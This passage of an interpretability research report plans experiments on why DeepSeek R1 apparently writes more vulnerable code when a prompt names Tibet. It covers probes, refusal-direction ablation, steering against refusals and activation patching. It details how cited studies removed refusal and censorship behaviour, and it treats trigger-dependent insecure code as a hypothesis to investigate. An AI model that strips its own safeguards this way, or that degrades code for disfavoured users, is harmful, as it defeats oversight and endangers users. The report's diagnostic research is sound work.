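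These results are compatible because programs differ in many ways besides security. For example, a secure login page might score 2.0 and its vulnerable version 2.3, while a secure payment form scores 5.0 and its vulnerable version 5.3. The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates secure from vulnerable code. An investigator studying R1 should therefore compare flawed and secure answers to the same task instead of looking for one threshold.

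The vulnerable programs were also 20% longer on average in one dataset. Melo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that length could predict, and the AUC barely changed. They also kept each pair entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that no probe was tested on a program after training on its near-identical partner. They could not rule out that the direction partly reflects whether someone has edited the code, because every secure program was a repaired version of a vulnerable one.

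The signal is weaker in a stricter test. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of flaw in Python code and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, from different projects. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, they gave the same written answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. So R1's written claim that its code is secure, as with the PayPal program, doesn't show that its activations contain no sign of a flaw. Comparing the probe with written answers may exaggerate its advantage, though. Rankings based on the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no" after step-by-step reasoning were closer to the probe's, and the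 probe was significantly better in only one of the five models.

Probes may also need training on the kinds of flaw under investigation. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a study of cryptographic code, says it is unclear whether steering learned from one type of vulnerability works on others. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trains a separate probe for each type, so it does not need a probe to work across types.

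### Why registering a flaw doesn't prevent it

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models are "often aware" of flaws in the code they are writing. In the paper's example, a function that hashes passwords with the outdated MD5 algorithm produced activations pointing towards the insecure end of a security direction. But a token's activation reflects that token, so the model may have recognised MD5 only once the name was already in the code. To show that the model registered the flaw before writing it, a probe would have to detect it before the first insecure token.

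Even an early signal may not affect which code a language model writes. Training teaches the model to predict typical code, and typical code contains flaws. Information about security may help the model predict a reviewer's comment, for instance, but have little influence on the next line of a program.

Yan and Yao tested this difference in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026). Their probes distinguished safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy, but the attention heads where probes worked best were not the ones that most affected the model's preference for safe code. They then steered the model by adding a "safe code" direction to selected heads. Without steering, 54.9% of programs contained cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in other people's browsers. Steering the heads with the best probes lowered this only to 52.9%,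 while steering those with the largest measured effect on the model's preference lowered it to 17.6%. The difference was smaller for the other four types of flaw. Yan and Yao also chose the settings using the test tasks, so the figures may overstate how well steering works.

For R1, the investigator could compare flawed Tibet and Norway answers to the same task. If a security probe detects the flaw at the end of the reasoning trace in the Tibet answers, but only while the model is writing the code in the Norway answers, the trigger probably affects an early decision about the program's structure. If the signal appears at the same point in both, the extra flaws may arise in the same way as ordinary ones. A strong signal before the Tibet flaws wouldn't by itself suggest sabotage, because a model's activations can also reflect ordinary flaws in the code it writes.

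## Removing a refusal or censorship direction to see whether the code recovers

A probe can show that R1 represents a Tibetan customer as politically sensitive, but not that this affects the code. Directional ablation can test whether it does by removing the direction that carries this information. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the effect CrowdStrike reported, but researchers have used ablation and similar methods to study refusals, and their results help in designing one.

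### The calculation

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model they studied, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a vector r, and dividing r by its length gives the direction r̂. The following operation removes that direction from an activation x:

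x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The term x · r̂ is the activation's score along the direction. In the toy example from the introduction, the login page for a firm in Tibet had the activation (4, 2, 5), the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the score was 6.4. Subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is (3.84, 0, 5.12), leaves (0.16, 2, −0.12). This is the same point as for the plain login page, and its score is zero.

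A direction removed at one layer can reappear, since later layers also write to the activation. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed it at every layer and every token. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the chosen direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

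To explain insecure code, the investigator can build the directions from political prompts and remove them only during the coding tests. This doesn't require a direction for harmful requests or a model with its safety training disabled.

Setting the score to zero can change activations more than necessary. The two neutral prompts in the toy example have an average score of 2.0, so a score of zero would be unusual for any prompt. *Steering the CensorShip* measures scores from the average activation of prompts that the model neither clearly refused nor clearly answered. An investigator could similarly set every score to the neutral average by subtracting (x · r̂ − 2.0) r̂. Both login pages would then end up at (1.36, 2, 1.48), and the neutral one would move less than if its score were set to zero.

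### Choosing which direction to remove

A half-suppressed refusal involves two properties, political sensitivity and refusal, and each needs its own ablation. The investigator can compute a direction for each property from the same sets of prompts used for the probes.

Frank found that the directions for political and harmful prompts are nearly perpendicular in the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. If the sensitivity and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.06 or less, removing one would leave the other with at least 99.8% of its length. A high sensitivity score at one layer might still cause a high refusal score at a later one.

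A sensitivity direction built only from Tibet and Norway prompts could mostly represent the word "Tibet". Removing it would then have about the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt, and the code would recover whichever explanation was correct. The investigator should instead build the direction from other triggers, such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and Falun Gong, and test it on Tibet. They should also check that the model can still say where the customer is based after the ablation.

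*Steering the CensorShip* shows how to build a refusal direction for a model that refuses only some of the time. Each prompt gets a refusal score based on sampled openings of the model's answer. An opening counts as 1 if it refuses, −1 if it complies and 0 if it is unclear, weighted by its probability. A prompt that the model refuses 80% of the time and answers 20% would score 0.6. The direction is the difference between the model's activations on refused and answered prompts, with each prompt weighted in proportion to its score.

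After the researchers reset activations to the reference point along this direction, the eight chat models in the study still refused harmful requests about half the time. The researchers had to push the activations past that point, towards compliance, to make refusals rare. An investigator studying code shouldn't do this in the main test, because a push towards compliance could improve the code even if the refusal direction had not caused the flaws.

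### When the model skips its reasoning

Models distilled from R1 often respond to political questions without reasoning, a behavior *Steering the CensorShip* calls "thought suppression". The paper tested three of these models on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The table shows how often each model skipped reasoning.

| Distilled model | Sensitive prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
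|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 5% | 2% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 3% | 2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model refused 32% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always without reasoning first. It answered another 44% without reasoning, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

In these models, the first token after the marker that opens the trace shows whether the model will reason. A blank line means the trace will end immediately, while a single line break means reasoning will follow. The researchers used the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens to build a thought-suppression direction for the 7-billion-parameter model. Pushing the activations against this direction made reasoning more likely. In one published example, the model then explained why Tiananmen Square is a taboo subject.

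The study didn't test coding prompts, but if the word "Tibet" sometimes made a model skip its reasoning before writing code, that alone could produce an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. For example, if the model skipped its reasoning in 20% of Tibet answers, 60% of those answers had a flaw, and the rest had flaws at the baseline rate of 19%, the overall rate would be 27.2%.

It is easy to check whether skipped reasoning is making the code worse without editing any activations. The investigator counts the empty traces, then repeats the test with each response prefilled with the marker that opens the reasoning trace and a single line break. DeepSeek recommends this prefill to make its models reason. If the code recovers, the skipped reasoning accounts for the effect.

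### Whether to let the model rewrite its trace

Removing a direction might improve the code by changing the model's plan or, later, by changing how the model writes the program. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities for refusals in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They steered the model on 100 harmful requests that it always refused, pushing its activations away from refusal rather than removing the refusal direction.

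| Steering during the run | Reasoning trace | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Steering worked better with no reasoning trace than with the original one, so the original trace seems to have reinforced the refusal. A trace written under steering reversed about half the refusals without further steering. The percentages appear to be the best results among the layers tested, so they may be somewhat inflated. They also come from one model, tested on harmful requests rather than political ones.

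For the main coding experiment, the model should write a new reasoning trace with the direction removed. The phrase "based in Tibet" may already have worsened the plan in the original trace, so reusing that trace could make removing the direction look ineffective.

Two further runs can then show when the direction matters. The investigator removes it only while the model writes the trace in the first run, and only while the model writes the code in the second. If only the first run repairs the code, the direction affects the plan, and if only the second does, it affects how the model carries out the plan.

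### What ablating political directions has shown so far

Frank removed a political-sensitivity direction from four small models and concluded that this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in three of them. The published counts are much less clear than that conclusion. Human coders read 32 answers from the three models with no direction removed and 32 for each direction removed.

| Answers out of 32 | No ablation | Political direction removed | Harmful-request direction removed |
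|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive, in line with the Chinese government | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made up or off topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a gain of two answers, or half a standard error. Removing the political direction gave 24 accurate or partly accurate answers, and removing the harmful-request direction gave 25, so this comparison doesn't show that the political direction had any special role.

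The refusal counts are also small. The distilled DeepSeek model refused two of 48 political prompts (4.2%), and removing the political direction eliminated both refusals. Frank also removed three control directions, each at six layers: a random one, one separating positive from negative text, and one separating formal from informal text. The largest change any of these made in the DeepSeek model was also two prompts (4.2 points). If an unrelated change to the model had a 50% chance of turning each refusal into an answer, both refusals would disappear a quarter of the time.

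Qwen3-8B gives a better test because it refused 17 of 72 prompts. Removing a political direction built from a broad set of eight topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%, or by roughly four prompts, while no control changed the count by more than two. Removing a direction built from Tiananmen prompts alone lowered the refusal rate on that topic from about 100% to zero, but four of the eight test prompts had also been used to choose the strength of the intervention. Frank reports a replication without this overlap, but the model refused none of the ten test prompts even before the ablation.

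The interventions on Qwen3-8B were also much stronger than simple removal. Frank multiplied the subtracted term by between 2 and 20, where 1 would remove the direction exactly. In the toy example, a multiplier of 8 would change the Tibet login page's score from 6.4 to −44.8 and the plain page's score from 1.4 to −9.8. Exact removal would make the two scores equal, but this multiplier would put them seven times as far apart as before and reverse their order.

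After these interventions, Qwen3-8B usually stopped refusing but rarely gave correct answers. For example, it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Among 96 answers at various strengths, 39% named the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that the direction also carries factual knowledge in this model. That is plausible, since ablating the harmful-request direction produced no wrong events, but the high multipliers may have contributed to the errors. In a coding experiment, the model might similarly stop treating the customer as sensitive but also lose information about what the program is supposed to do.

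*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a larger model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model that refused or evaded 92% of 340 questions about Chinese politics. Pushing its activations away from refusal at 16 layers lowered this to 24%. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests, so the intervention was fairly specific to politics. In two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%. The researchers didn't measure whether the new political answers were accurate.

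The 80-billion-parameter model solved 95.7% of 164 short programming problems before steering and 93.9% afterwards, a difference of three problems. Its score on engineering exam questions fell by 9 points, which is more than the gap CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. Steering can therefore barely affect simple coding while damaging related abilities, and these tests didn't measure whether the code was secure.

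### Control directions that disturb the model equally

A random direction is a poor control for ablation because removing it barely changes the activation. In an activation with 3,584 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about one-sixtieth of the length (1/√3584). The sensitivity direction may account for much more. If removing the sensitivity direction changes the code and removing a random one doesn't, the reason could be that the first removal changes the activation more.

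*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches controls by their effect on the model's output, adjusting the strength of each direction until all of them shift the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same average amount. For code, the investigator could measure this shift on ordinary programming tasks and add each control direction at the strength that produces the same average shift as the ablation.

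Another control is to randomly swap which prompt in each pair is labeled sensitive, then recompute the direction. The shuffled direction can be very close to the real one. In Luo and colleagues' test of a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8. None of the 320 random directions matched the original's effect.

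If removing a shuffled direction also repairs the code, that is weak evidence against the sensitivity direction when the two directions are nearly the same, so the investigator should report each control's cosine with the real direction. It would also help to test control directions that represent a real distinction, such as one separating a tobacco lobby from a bakery. If removing that direction repairs the Tibet code just as well, general disapproval is a better explanation than Chinese censorship.

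If none of 20 matched controls lowers the vulnerability rate as much as the real direction does, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. This is the lowest p-value 20 controls can give, so the test needs at least about 20 to get below 0.05.

The investigator should also choose the layers and strength on pilot tasks and then leave them unchanged. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested this procedure on seven behaviours in four models. Raj first selected settings expected to lower scores by no more than 1 point on any of three general benchmarks. Only 37.5% of them stayed within that limit and still changed the behaviour on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities that those benchmarks didn't test.

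### The missing experiment on code

The experiment needs Tibet prompts and neutral prompts, each run with and without the ablation. The neutral prompts with ablation matter even though there is no censorship to remove from them, because ablation can change behaviour on tasks a model never refuses. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with versions from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. The task was to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, and neither original model ever refused it. The modified versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 points in one case and 7.4 in the other.

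Ablation might likewise make all code safer or all code worse. The closest study of code, *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026), removed refusal directions from three Qwen models and found that over 93% of their Python code remained syntactically valid. It did not test ordinary requests for secure code.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 would be a good choice for this experiment. CrowdStrike reported the coding effect in that model, and Arditi and colleagues showed that ablation works in other models of similar size. With a smaller distilled model, the investigator would first have to show that the trigger worsens its code.

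The table uses CrowdStrike's figures for R1 and invents the results with ablation. It treats the 19% baseline as the rate for Norway.

| Vulnerability rate | No ablation | Sensitivity direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet | 27.2% | 20.0% |
| Norway | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Gap in points | 8.2 | 1.0 |

The mediation share is the fraction of the gap that disappears:

mediation share = 1 − (gap with ablation / gap without ablation) = 1 − 1.0/8.2 = 88%

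As the Norway rate didn't change, this equals the fall in the Tibet rate divided by the original gap, or 7.2/8.2.

This estimate needs a lot of data. With 250 answers per arm, the fall of 7.2 points has a standard error of 3.8 points. Even if the investigator treats the 8.2-point gap as known exactly, the 95% interval for the mediation share runs from −3% to 178%, so the direction could account for none of the effect or all of it. With 3,000 answers per arm, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the interval narrows to about 62% to 114%. Values above 100% mean the Tibet code became better than the neutral code.

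If mentioning Tibet adds only 4.4 points to the rate for a control system, an estimated recovery of 88% from 3,000 answers per arm would have an interval of roughly 40% to 140%. With ten answers to each of 300 tasks, the interval should again be calculated from the per-task differences.

### What each result would mean

| Tibet rate, before and after ablation | Norway rate, before and after | Matched controls | Likely explanation |
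|---|---|---|---|
| 27% → 20% | 19% → 19% | Little change | The extra flaws depend on the direction |
| 27% → 20% | 19% → 19% | Tibet rate also falls | Any disturbance of this size weakens the effect |
| 27% → 20% | 19% → 12% | Little change | Ablation makes all code safer, and the trigger's effect remains |
| 27% → 35% | 19% → 27% | Both rates rise | The intervention damaged the model, and the trigger's effect remains |
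| 27% → 35% | 19% → 35% | Both rates rise | The damage hides the trigger's effect |
| 27% → 27% | 19% → 19% | Little change | The direction isn't needed, or the ablation was incomplete |

The formula alone can mislead when the intervention damages the model. If both rates end at 35%, the gap is zero and the mediation share is 100%, although the Tibet code has become worse. The investigator should claim a recovery only if the Tibet rate falls towards the original neutral rate while the Norway rate and the share of working programs stay about the same.

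If the Tibet rate doesn't change, the ablation may have removed too little. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five didn't fully capture refusals in other contexts. Political sensitivity could also span several directions. The investigator can check this by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation. If the probe still separates the triggers from neutral places on unseen topics, the investigator should remove more directions and compare the result with removing the same number of control directions. If the probe fails and the code is still worse, that is fairly good evidence against a half-suppressed refusal as the cause.

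Comparing the two ablations narrows down the cause further. If removing either the sensitivity direction or the refusal direction alone repairs the code, while matched controls don't, a half-suppressed refusal is the most natural explanation. If only removing the sensitivity direction works, the model reacts to the topic in a way that doesn't involve refusal, perhaps through a bad association. If only removing the refusal direction works, something other than Chinese political sensitivity may be activating the refusal direction, such as general disapproval of the customer.

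If removing the direction lowered the rate only from 27.2% to 24%, the mediation share would be 39%. The direction might then be one of several causes, or it might capture only part of a single cause. Removing more directions could help distinguish these possibilities, though each removal increases the risk of damaging the model.

If the model often refuses a trigger, ablation can hide an improvement by changing which requests produce code. In the earlier example, 100 Falun Gong requests produced 45 refusals and 55 programs, 15 of which (27%) were flawed. Suppose the model answers all 100 after the ablation. The 55 requests it answered before now produce 11 flawed programs (20%), and the 45 it had refused produce 16. The overall rate is still 27%, even though the rate for the first 55 requests fell. Tibet is a better trigger for this experiment because R1 didn't refuse Tibet requests outright.

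The investigator can also run the test in reverse by adding the sensitivity direction to the Norway prompts, at the strength it normally has in Tibet prompts. If the vulnerability rate rises from 19% towards 27% and matched controls don't raise it, the direction is enough to worsen the code without any mention of Tibet. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a direction disturbs models more than ablating one, so the investigator should again check that the programs still work.

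## Swapping activations to locate where the effect arises

Unlike ablation, which tests a direction the investigator already suspects, activation patching can start without a candidate. The investigator compares a run whose prompt names Tibet with one whose prompt names Norway, and searches the model for the places where their differences affect the code. Nobody appears to have published such a search for CrowdStrike's effect, but researchers have used patching to study how models refuse political questions, answer factual ones and judge existing code.

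### One swap, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. To study the Tibet effect, the investigator would:

1. Run the neutral prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the trigger prompt, which is identical except for the place name, and measure one outcome, such as how likely the model is to write a secure database query.
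3. Run the trigger prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved neutral one.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and measure the outcome again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers, tokens and attention heads.

If the outcome returns to its neutral level, the overwritten activation was carrying the trigger's influence.

Swapping an activation is more selective than setting it to zero. Both prompts ask for the same program in the same language, so the swap changes only what differs between Tibet and Norway, while zeroing also removes the information they share. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how zeroing can mislead. In a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons (single numbers inside a layer) cut the model's preference for the right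 answer by 27%, but replacing them with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons held a nearly constant signal that every answer needed, with no sign of information about any particular city. In a coding test, zeroing could similarly pick out a head that the model needs for any SQL query, whoever the customer is.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The necessity test replaces an activation in the trigger run with the corresponding one from the neutral run. If the code recovers, the trigger's effect depended on the replaced activation. The sufficiency test copies an activation from the trigger run into the neutral run. If the code gets worse, that activation can make the code worse even when the prompt never mentions Tibet.

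Papers use "sufficient" and "necessary" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda would say that a neutral activation that repairs the trigger run is "sufficient to restore" the normal behaviour, while this report, like Frank, calls the same swap a necessity test. It is safest to check which run supplied the activation.

The two tests can find different components. If the code gets worse only when two heads both carry the trigger's signal, neutralising either one repairs it, so the necessity test finds both. The sufficiency test finds neither, because inserting one head's signal isn't enough. If either head can do the damage alone, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test finds neither. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which patched a model while it judged whether code was vulnerable, also found unequal effects in the two patching directions.

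### Choosing a point where secure and insecure code part

Patching needs an outcome that the investigator can measure thousands of times, and generating and judging whole programs is too slow for that. A database query offers a convenient fork:

| Part | Code |
|---|---|
| Shared beginning | `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name =` |
| Secure ending | `?", (name,))` |
| Insecure ending | `'" + name + "'")` |

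The secure form is a parameterised query, which passes the name to the database as data, separately from the command. The insecure form joins the name to the command, which allows SQL injection. Models write both. In one task from *A.S.E* (2025), a code security benchmark, a large Qwen model wrote a parameterised query, while another response joined the strings, which worked but left the code vulnerable.

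In each run, the investigator gives the model the shared beginning and measures the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each ending. The outcome is the secure ending's log-probability minus the insecure ending's. The results in the table are invented, on the assumption that the model always writes one of the two endings.

| Run | Log-probability difference | Chance of the insecure ending |
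|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | 4.7% |
| Trigger | 1.0 | 26.9% |
| Trigger, with one neutral activation | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Neutral, with one trigger activation | 2.2 | 10.0% |

The trigger lowers the difference by 2.0, and the neutral activation restores 1.6 of that:

recovery = (2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 80%

The swap in the other direction produces 0.8 of the 2.0, so sufficiency is 40%.

The size of the recovery depends on the scale, and would be 90% if measured by the probability of the insecure ending. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the log-probability difference most, because components' contributions to it roughly add up, whereas one component's effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of measure can change the conclusions.

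Patching in the two directions can correctly give different results, here 80% and 40%. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. In this example the interaction is 0.8, and the activation has twice as much influence when the rest of the model is also processing Tibet. When the researchers ranked attention heads in several models by each direction of patching, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for prompts that differed by one word, but as low as 0.10 for prompts that differed more. This is a good reason to compare Tibet with Norway instead of with a prompt that names no customer.

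A swap that disrupts the model's output in general can also look like a trigger effect. Suppose a swap into the neutral run cuts the probability of the secure ending from 95% to 2% and that of the insecure ending from 5% to 1%. The difference between their log-probabilities falls from about 3 to 0.7, even though the model has become less likely to write insecure SQL and would mostly write something else. The investigator should therefore record both log-probabilities as well as the difference.

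The example's gap of 2.0 is larger than CrowdStrike's result, which corresponds to a change of only about 0.5 on this scale. An investigator would probably have to select tasks with gaps larger than that. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, similarly kept only cases where the probabilities differed by more than 0.1. In code, some large gaps will reflect quirks of wording, so a selected task should also show the gap with other neutral places, such as Denmark.

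### Fixing the reasoning trace

R1's traces for Tibet and Norway soon diverge, after which tokens at the same position no longer correspond. The simplest solution is to put the same trace, with the place name removed, and the same partial program into both runs. The runs then differ only in the prompt, so patching shows how the prompt affects the code other than by changing the trace's text.

If replacing whole traces has shown that most of the effect passes through their text, the fork should be in the trace. For example, the investigator could stop the trace at "For the database query, I'll use" and compare the log-probabilities of "parameterised statements" and "string formatting" as continuations.

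### From whole layers to single heads

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, by swapping the entire activation at each combination of layer and token. Before the first layer, only the place name differs, so swapping its token there restores everything. By the last layer, only the token just before the fork can affect the next token. Swaps in between show at which layers the influence moves and which tokens hold it. In one medical model in *What's in a Name?*, swapping had its largest effect at the last token of the drug's name in layer 4, but at the last token of the prompt in layer 25.

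The next step is to swap the outputs of single attention heads around the layers where the influence moves. Path patching then limits a swap's effect to one later component, which can show whether a head affects the code directly or by changing what another head does.

A full sweep needs a separate run for every component, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution patching as a faster first screen. This method estimates each swap's effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the outcome's sensitivity to that activation. One backward pass gives the sensitivities for all components. The estimates can be wrong, so the best candidates still need exact swaps. A probe is a poor substitute for this screen because, for each type of flaw that Yan and Yao studied, the most influential head they found ranked 64th or lower by probe accuracy.

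### A censorship circuit in Qwen3-8B

The closest published example is *How Alignment Routes*, in which Frank looked for the attention heads that link political content to refusal in Qwen3-8B. The main test used 120 pairs of one political and one neutral question, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. Frank took the start of the model's answer to the neutral question and measured how much less likely it became after the political one.

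Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads. Frank used methods that need less compute to narrow them to ten, then patched only those. Head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combination of necessity, at 1.13% of the gap, and sufficiency, at 0.34%. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' results 10,000 times, none of the ten heads ever matched head 17's combined score.

Frank calls this head a gate. It attends mainly to the sensitive word in political questions, and to punctuation in neutral ones. It contributes little to the model's output directly, ranking 292nd by direct contribution, but it influences later "amplifier" heads, mostly in layers 22 and 23, which strengthen the signal towards refusal. Removing the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank checked. In a smaller test, removing it weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% when random heads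 at similar depths were removed.

Frank found the same order of gate and amplifiers in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, though in different places.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

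These percentages are low partly because many components contribute. If 1,152 heads shared the gap equally, each would account for 0.09%. The outcome may also understate the gate's role in censorship. Even an uncensored model is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square by discussing the Berlin Wall, so the change of subject may account for much of the gap. The SQL fork avoids this problem because neither ending mentions the customer.

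Besides attention heads, the circuit includes the blocks in each layer that process tokens one at a time. These blocks accounted for about 23% of the direct contribution to the output across all topics, and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Frank didn't work out what they compute.

The study also provides little evidence about Tibet. Of the 15 political topics, only Tiananmen produced consistent refusals, on all eight prompts. An automated classifier labelled half the answers about Tibet factual and half slanted, with no refusals. The gate's scores are averages over all the topics, so they don't establish that the gate responds to the word "Tibet", let alone that it affects code.

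The circuit may have changed in newer models. In a small comparison of 24 prompts, Frank found that refusals fell from 33% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, while an automated score for slanted answers reached its maximum. The strongest head's direct contribution to refusal also fell sharply.

### Internal effects and visible ones

A component can clearly affect an internal measurement without changing what the model writes. Frank removed different groups of attention heads from Phi-4-mini and counted its refusals of harmful requests, first with an automated screen and later with human raters on a separate sample.

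| Heads removed | Refusals, automated | Refusals, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| 26 heads, mostly in other layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | – | 8 of 33 |

Removing the gate had almost no visible effect, although it was the strongest head in Phi's internal tests. Refusals fell substantially only when the groups of heads spread across layers were removed. None of these conditions removed a random group of the same size, so general damage to the model might account for some of the drop. In Gemma, removing the corresponding groups of heads changed only one refusal in 30.

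Adding a signal can have a larger effect than removing one. Frank wrote harmful requests in a simple cipher, and Phi stopped refusing them. Inserting the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request restored refusals in 58 of 120 cases, by an automated count. A similar test on political prompts in Qwen restored no refusals.

For R1, a recovery of 80% at the SQL fork would therefore be a lead, but the investigator would still have to show that the same swap improves complete programs. It makes sense to overwrite activations only at the prompt's tokens, since the tokens of the generated programs won't match position by position. A judge can score the code, with the same neutral runs and sample sizes as in the ablation experiment. If the vulnerability rate doesn't fall, the component may affect SQL queries but not most other flaws, or the model may produce the same code through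 another mechanism.

### Shared circuitry or one trigger

Suppose swapping the activations of a group of attention heads fixes the model's code on Tibet tasks. These heads might be part of general censorship circuitry, or they might respond only to Tibet. The investigator can find out by choosing the heads using half the Tibet tasks, then testing the same heads on new tasks with other customers.

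| Customer in the new prompt | Shared censorship circuitry | General disapproval | Distraction | Circuitry specific to Tibet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
| Uyghur group | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Islamic State | Recovery if the heads also serve ordinary refusals | Recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Tobacco lobby | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
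| Puppet theatre | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery | No recovery |

Each customer should have its own neutral partner. The investigator should also report the raw change, because percentage recovery becomes meaningless when a phrase barely affects the code. If the puppet theatre lowers the difference by only 0.1, a swap that adds 0.1 counts as 100% recovery.

Running a separate search for each trigger and comparing the lists of heads would be weaker evidence, because different lists for Tibet and the Uyghurs would not imply different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models that were copying tokens of different frequencies. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most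 of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect real differences in models trained to follow two separate rules.

Swapping activations between the two triggers is a more direct test. If the investigator copies the heads' activations from a Uyghur run into a Tibet run and the code stays equally bad, the heads probably carry something the two topics share. The investigator can test for a half-suppressed refusal by copying neutral activations into the same heads while the model answers political questions. If this also reduces refusals or slanted answers, the coding effect probably involves some of the same mechanisms.

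These tests need a control that swaps in activations from an unrelated run. In another experiment, Yavuz gave models riddles, including one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked for the main character made most of the models answer Simba. Copying randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. But copying the selected neurons from an unrelated riddle also removed a median of 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer, depending on the model, so part of the original effect was disruption. For code, the investigator could copy the selected heads' activations from a Denmark run into a Norway run, which should change very little.

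### Unequal prompts and backup components

The two tokens in a swap must play the same role. If one place name takes two tokens and the other takes three, every later token shifts by one position, and the swap might put the activation for "based" where the one for "in" should be. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) identifies this as a general obstacle to patching natural prompts. *What's in a Name?* kept only prompts of equal length, which left 168 sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead matched section markers in the two prompts and interpolated between them. There are so many place names to choose from here that requiring equal length is only a small restriction.

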